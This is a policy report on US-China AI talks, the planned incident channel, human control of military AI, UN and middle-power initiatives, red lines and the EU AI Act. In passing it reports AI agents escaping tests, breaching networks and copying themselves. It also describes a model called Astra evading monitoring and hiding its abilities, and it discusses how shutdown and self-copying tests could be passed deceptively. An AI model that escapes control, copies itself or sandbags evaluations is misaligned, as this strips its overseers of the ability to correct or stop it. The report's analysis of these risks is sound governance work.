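The United States and China have promised to keep talking about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious accidents. They may also have promised to keep people involved in military decisions, but the details come from an American official's television interview. These promises fall far short of a ban or a limit on the speed of AI development. The two governments often describe their agreements differently.

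### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle that neither provided for inspections nor defined control. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (May 2026) notes that little further cooperation on AI had followed.

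The statement also leaves out the AI systems that inform the decision. If AI software reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, a president might have ten minutes to decide. The president would be formally in control but would have no time to check whether the software is right.

### An agreement to talk

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. TAG24 reports that Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as governing it.

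These aims are compatible, but Bessent's is narrower and puts more of the burden on China. Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so a rule to keep models away from criminals would restrict those companies more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

The summit's main slogan was just as ambiguous. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity", which is fair for a slogan, but similar ambiguity would be dangerous in a rule about when to report a runaway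 AI system.

Chinese commentators were suspicious of the talks from the start. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and others in China thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI.

### Two names for one dialogue

Xi visited Washington in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. The White House also announced a channel for communicating about "SI incidents" and said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

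China confirmed the dialogue and the channel as part of an eight-point consensus, but called the subject artificial intelligence. Its foreign ministry politely avoided adopting the American term, saying only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports. The difference remained in November, when Bessent spoke in New York about a dialogue on "superintelligence". Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, wrote that he had described a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

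Some researchers want to ban superintelligence in the strict sense. If the word also covers a translation app, as it does in the American usage, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban AI. Negotiators who wanted to limit only the most dangerous systems would need another name for them.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said that it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but he warned against illusions about their differences.

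The next round of talks was due around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, on 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi met there for an hour, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate round of talks. On the day the leaders met, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

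### A promise about military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

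Xi's words are consistent with a military promise but do not amount to one. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the promise in any written statement released after the talks. The promise may well be real, since leaders often agree to things in private, but nobody outside the talks can tell exactly what Xi accepted.

Bessent's description is also inconsistent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no *major* operation should start without a human. A commander who approved an offensive but let drones choose their own targets would comply with the second rule but not the first.

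According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

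### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement, though they have not said which incidents it would cover or what a warning would contain. Paul Triolo, a critic of export controls, and several other analysts told VOA what such a channel would require.

Governments would first have to learn about incidents themselves. Companies run most frontier AI, so each country would need a law or another system requiring them to report serious failures quickly. Amodei's proposed law would create such a duty in the United States. Without such a duty, the US government could learn of an American company's accident from the Chinese government before the company reported it.

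The two sides would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The higher threshold could bring notice too late to prevent the harm, while the lower one would give earlier warning but could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully.

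Triolo thinks both countries would need dedicated technical staff to understand the messages, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders.

The two sides would also have to protect sensitive information. A useful warning might reveal what an unreleased American model can do, or which Chinese networks are easy to enter. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well they handle this. They could agree in advance on a short form that lists times, affected systems and the steps needed to stop the agent, but omits the model's design.

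A well-designed channel can still fail if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Don't Blink*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly, while Xi wants envoys to settle matters first. A permanent technical desk would suit Xi better than a direct phone line between the leaders, provided its staff could act without waiting for permission.

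### An agent in the wrong network

Suppose an AI agent escapes during an American company's test of its hacking skills and enters the computers of a Chinese power company. This is plausible, since VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

1. The power company's engineers notice an intruder coming from rented American servers. They cannot tell whether it is a runaway test or the US military preparing to cut off the electricity.
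2. The company reports the intrusion to Beijing. Because it affects the power grid, it passes the agreed threshold, and the Chinese desk sends Washington the times and the addresses of the servers.
3. The American desk asks AI developers to check their tests. One of them recognises the agent and stops it.
4. Washington tells Beijing when the agent stopped, which passwords it stole, and where it may have left copies of itself.
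5. Chinese engineers check that the intrusion ended at the stated time, change the passwords and search for the copies.

The evidence in the American reply matters more than the assurance that the attack was an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Let $d$ be the probability that Beijing initially gives to a deliberate attack. Let $a$ be the chance that Washington would send a convincing notice after an accident, and $b$ the chance that it could send an equally convincing one after a deliberate attack. Once the notice arrives, the probability of a deliberate attack is

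$$\frac{db}{db+(1-d)a}$$

If Beijing's initial estimate is 50% and both kinds of notice are equally likely, its estimate stays at 50%. If details that are hard to fake make $a$ 90% and $b$ 10%, the estimate falls to 10%.

But with the same figures, if no notice comes, the probability rises to 90%, because silence on a channel that usually works looks like guilt. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the July attack to trace it to its own agents. If the target had been a Chinese power company, an honest American government might have had nothing to report for more than a week, and its silence on a working channel could have made Beijing more suspicious. Domestic reporting and fast tracing are therefore at least as important as the channel between the two governments.

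### The hotline and the rules at sea

The press has compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The actual hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, carried typed messages. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the previous autumn, the two leaders had sometimes waited hours for each other's letters. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the Arab-Israeli war.

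The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 went further by regulating behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It also required warnings before exercises that could endanger shipping. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

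| Arrangement | What it covers | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Written messages between the governments in an emergency | All weapons and military operations |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | How ships and aircraft behave near each other | The size, weapons and deployment of the fleets |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | Warnings about serious AI incidents, with no published threshold | How companies and armies build, test and use AI |

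Neither the hotline agreement nor the naval agreement limited the Cold War arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the hotline was in place. The superpowers agreed to limits in separate treaties, signing the partial test ban less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement and their first limits on missiles the day after the naval agreement. Talking about accidents did not prevent them from negotiating limits, but the timing does not show that it helped.

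Washington and Beijing could follow the example of the naval agreement without settling how fast AI should advance. They could, for example, require developers to cut off internet access during hacking tests or to give each agent an identifier that a victim could look up. Such rules would make accidents rarer, whereas the channel only helps after one has happened. Both countries could still build the most capable AI they can.

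### What the channel does about loss of control

The channel's main benefit is that it would make a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It could also help stop a system that had crossed a border. If an American AI agent copied itself to servers in China, no American company or court could switch them off, but Chinese officials could if they knew which servers it was on.

The channel helps only if someone notices the problem. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when told to, and a system that did so on its own might cause an incident that neither government knew about. The channel also cannot help a developer regain control of a system that has become too capable to stop.

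Sharing information about accidents might do more good by changing what governments believe. If the evidence worried the more optimistic government, it could make restraint possible. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that honestly showing China what American companies have seen is "a huge way to influence" it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), which quotes her, proposed that the United States begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

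### Why neither side has accepted a limit

Trump's objection is partly economic. After the Shenzhen summit, Frudd reports, he said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are consistent if he means rules that each country writes for itself, which is roughly what the White House Accord asks of American companies.

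Bessent's reasons are mostly about security. He calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On 8 September he ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank points out that this could mean he would consider a pause if China cooperated, or that he would reject one regardless.

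Beijing's objection to slowing AI development is less clear. It appears mostly in state media and in China's complaints about export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold back its development. The Global Times' suspicion of Amodei's call for pacing is understandable, since a slowdown that preserved the current ranking would leave China in second place. Xi asks for AI to stay under human control, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. But a government can endorse human control without slowing AI development.

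Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions in a post, which many observers took as Beijing's own. The United States would have to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and show that any rules applied equally to its own companies, for example through outside audits.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the condition about its own companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. That assessment is somewhat generous, because the audits have not begun and a state law does not bind the federal government.

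Threats to both countries can be hard to separate from the competition between them. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is a shared threat, since neither country wants terrorists to have such a weapon. But recursive self-improvement is potentially the most dangerous capability and also the most valuable one in the competition. Beijing could call an American proposal to limit it an attempt to stop China from catching up, and Washington could call a Chinese proposal an attempt to end the American lead.

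### Whether more is possible

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so both sides have a reason to keep competing. VOA reports that he still expects the dialogue to help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick, who works at Toner's centre, thinks discussing risk is the most realistic short-term goal.

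The Center for American Progress believes the two sides could do more without trusting each other. An uncontrollable American model that caused chaos in China could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, so the party has a selfish reason to want limits on American companies and might accept limits on Chinese companies in return. The think tank called for five outcomes from the September talks: an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control. The governments announced the channel and a date for further talks, but no mandate to discuss pacing.

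Fudan University also considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. So far, though, events fit McGuire's view better. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, the last two times after the most alarming AI accident yet, and neither accepted a limit on development. They could still accept one, because McGuire's argument depends on China believing it can catch up and on both governments thinking the danger is tolerable, and either belief could change quickly.

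Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The leaders will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because they still have to finalise tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They could realistically agree on a threshold for the incident channel in Miami, which would be more useful than another general statement about human control.

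## The United Nations and the middle powers

Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but they would still suffer if one in the United States or China lost control of its AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses *middle power* for a country or bloc in this position whose market, regional influence or laws still give it some say over AI. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that building international safety rules now falls to such countries because the United States and China have put their own interests first. Middle powers can press for rules through the United Nations, or use their factories and markets as leverage.

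### What the UN can do

The General Assembly set up two AI bodies in 2025 under resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all 193 member states can discuss the findings with companies and researchers. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or make a company disclose anything. The resolution also limits both to non-military AI, which excludes much of what the great powers fear from each other.

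According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, the panel's first report warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Governments discussed the report at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Dialogue will next meet in May 2027. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold between the two meetings.

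The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, describe its report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The report will serve that purpose only if Washington and Beijing believe it. The panel could still be useful, because a government that dismisses a rival's warnings might accept evidence that neither side produced.

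The Security Council can impose binding obligations on every UN member, but China and the United States can each veto them. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, describes the September sessions. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on AI governance.

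The middle powers' main initiative that week came from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not specify those thresholds, who would measure them, or what the assembled states could decide.

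DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* points out that the call doesn't ask anyone to slow down either. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN agency modelled on the IAEA but is open to other arrangements, so that nobody rejects the idea just because it involves the UN. None of the Security Council's five permanent members, including Britain and France, signed at the launch.

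### Red lines

A year earlier, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced prohibitions for all AI developers and users. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation. The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" and left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most heads of state.

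The campaign gives examples of red lines without endorsing particular ones, and two of them directly concern loss of control. One would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The other, called the *termination principle*, would prohibit systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them.

To make a red line testable, governments would have to agree on a procedure and a pass mark, and give testers enough access. For a ban on self-copying, testers could put a model in an isolated network and count how often it installed a working copy of itself on another machine. If the model failed 3,000 times in a row, they could be 95% confident that its success rate was below one in 1,000.

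Even that might be too lenient. Suppose 700 agents, about as many as joined the July attack, each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of copying itself. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 50%. A model that can hide its abilities, as Astra can when told to, might also pass a test it should fail.

Self-improvement is harder to test because companies already use AI in their research. If one signature counts as authorisation, a manager could approve a fully automated research programme once and never look at it again. A useful rule would specify what a human must understand and approve at each stage.

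The termination principle looks easier to test, since inspectors could order a shutdown and time how long it took to stop every copy. A developer running a cooperative model in its own data centre would probably pass. But nobody can shut down copies of a model that people have downloaded. Taken literally, the principle would therefore forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model capable of escaping control.

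The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and define them in Geneva in July. Under their plan, governments would start work on a General Assembly resolution by December, or a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations. The campaign held six workshops in five countries, where participants kept raising the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. But the 22 leaders named no forbidden capability in their September call. After Trump's speech, the United States will almost certainly not be part of an enforceable agreement by 31 December. A smaller group of states could still open negotiations without it.

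### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

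WAICO's main functions are meant to spread AI. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists them as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed stretching the concept of national security, presumably a criticism of American export controls.

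This appeals to countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about superintelligence. But none of these functions would limit what a Chinese laboratory may build, and support for open-source AI could conflict with the termination principle. China also says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A country can support more than one of these efforts. Kazakhstan helped to found WAICO, and its president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call.

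### A coalition against superintelligence

In late 2025, Alex Amadori and his co-authors proposed a treaty that middle powers could start without the United States or China. They think a middle power that does nothing is making a "Vassal's Wager". It allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will win the race without losing control of its AI, and that it will keep its own sovereignty afterward.

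Any country could join the coalition. Members would accept a system for verifying that nobody was developing superintelligence, such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. A non-member that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force.

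Members would impose each penalty together, at thresholds announced in advance, so that a superpower could not easily single out one of them for retaliation. No member would have to act until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so a small country could sign early without facing the United States alone.

The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce more than a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates but have less than a tenth of its people. The coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Nigeria. Many of those governments want faster access to AI, so the coalition would probably have to promise them a share of it.

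Amadori and his co-authors expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, until each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and neither would want to be left outside. This might work, but China has more reason to join first, because it is behind. If it did, the coalition would look to Washington like an alliance led by its main rival, which could make the United States race harder.

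The proposal acknowledges that timing is another weakness. A critic argued that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence in two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance to win. A supporter replied that sanctions could still slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. Few middle powers have the forces to make such a deterrent credible, and many rely on the United States for their defence.

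### Chips and markets

The coalition's leverage would come mostly from a few countries that make things frontier developers cannot easily replace.

| Leverage | Who has it | How soon it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | The Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany | Over years, because existing machines would keep working | The machines need American components |
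| The most advanced processors | Taiwan | Within months | Taiwan needs American help against China |
| Specialised memory for AI chips | South Korea, home to two of the three makers | Within months | The third maker is American, and US troops help defend South Korea |
| Access to customers | The EU and other large markets | As companies lose revenue | Local businesses lose the best AI |

The Netherlands could block exports of ASML's lithography machines, but the company's monopoly gives it only partial leverage. ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, so the United States could retaliate by halting their production. A Dutch embargo would do little against China, because export controls already keep the most advanced machines out. It would mainly hurt the United States and the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply it with chips.

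Taiwan and South Korea could do more damage, and sooner, by withholding processors and memory, but they also have the strongest reasons not to. Even if they did, American companies could go on training models with the millions of chips they already own. An embargo therefore has to begin years before anyone can build superintelligence, when leaders are least likely to see the need for it. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September call, while South Korea and Japan were not among its first signatories.

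Countries with large markets can also refuse to buy. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Excluded developers would lose revenue, but the excluding country would have to do without some of the best AI or buy it from the other superpower. Brookings proposes that middle powers coordinate their public procurement to give alternative suppliers a large enough market. This would take time, but it would make a later threat to exclude American or Chinese products more believable.

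### The EU AI Act

The EU already regulates foreign developers through its AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses *systemic risk*. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions problems of human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. Companies can sign an accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control.

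Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. A developer might accept such a fine to win a race, but losing the European market would do it more harm.

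By early December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them against American companies. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the Act. He thinks middle powers would achieve more by governing how people use AI in their own countries.

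People also disagree about whether European rules would change AI models elsewhere. When the EU tightened its privacy law, many companies rebuilt their systems and used them worldwide because running two sets was expensive. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that this will not happen with AI, since a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. Others reply that the code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. This reply is more convincing for training that makes a model safer than for paperwork and filters, which a company can limit to Europe.

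The Act also has a gap on loss of control, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is therefore doubtful that the EU could have acted beforehand against the internal model behind most of the July attack.

Other middle powers have much weaker rules. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, including the EU, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Several governments had set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none could act on their findings.

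### Dependence and retaliation

Middle powers may be afraid to use the leverage they have. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, points out that EU members still depend on the United States for intelligence, logistics and deterrence. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American technology companies. The United States could also offer one member of a coalition a private deal to leave. A supporter of Amadori's plan suggested heavy penalties for defecting, but admitted that the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to buy off if it expected superintelligence to end its independence, but few governments have said they expect this.

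Some analysts would rather make middle powers less dependent first. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that they pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build their own frontier models. Forethought doubts that they could catch up with the United States. It recommends that they secure access to American AI and build up industries that powerful AI will need, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors. It says they should then try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them.

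Uppsala's plan would give middle powers a real say in decisions about AI, but it would also add another developer to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually means fewer precautions. Forethought's plan avoids adding a developer, but it leaves someone else to build superintelligence and decide which orders the system refuses.

### Groundwork before an agreement

Without the two leading countries, a treaty may bind only countries that were never going to build superintelligence. The red lines campaign cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which smaller states concluded even though the largest military powers refused to join. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and Finland, Estonia and Latvia, whose leaders all signed the September call, recently left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

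The better argument for acting early is that governments will need definitions, tests and trained inspectors if the leading AI states ever decide to cooperate. Schwab and colleagues cite research by the British think tank Chatham House, which expects serious coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions. Middle powers could create some of these institutions now. They could give their evaluation bodies legal powers, require developers to report incidents in a common format, and test network taps and other verification tools in data centres on their own territory.

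The Cold War offers a precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests with a worldwide network of seismic stations. They ran trials for years before governments began negotiating a complete test ban in 1994, and the negotiators built on the scientists' work. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because China and the United States have not ratified it. But the monitoring network is operating, and it has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.
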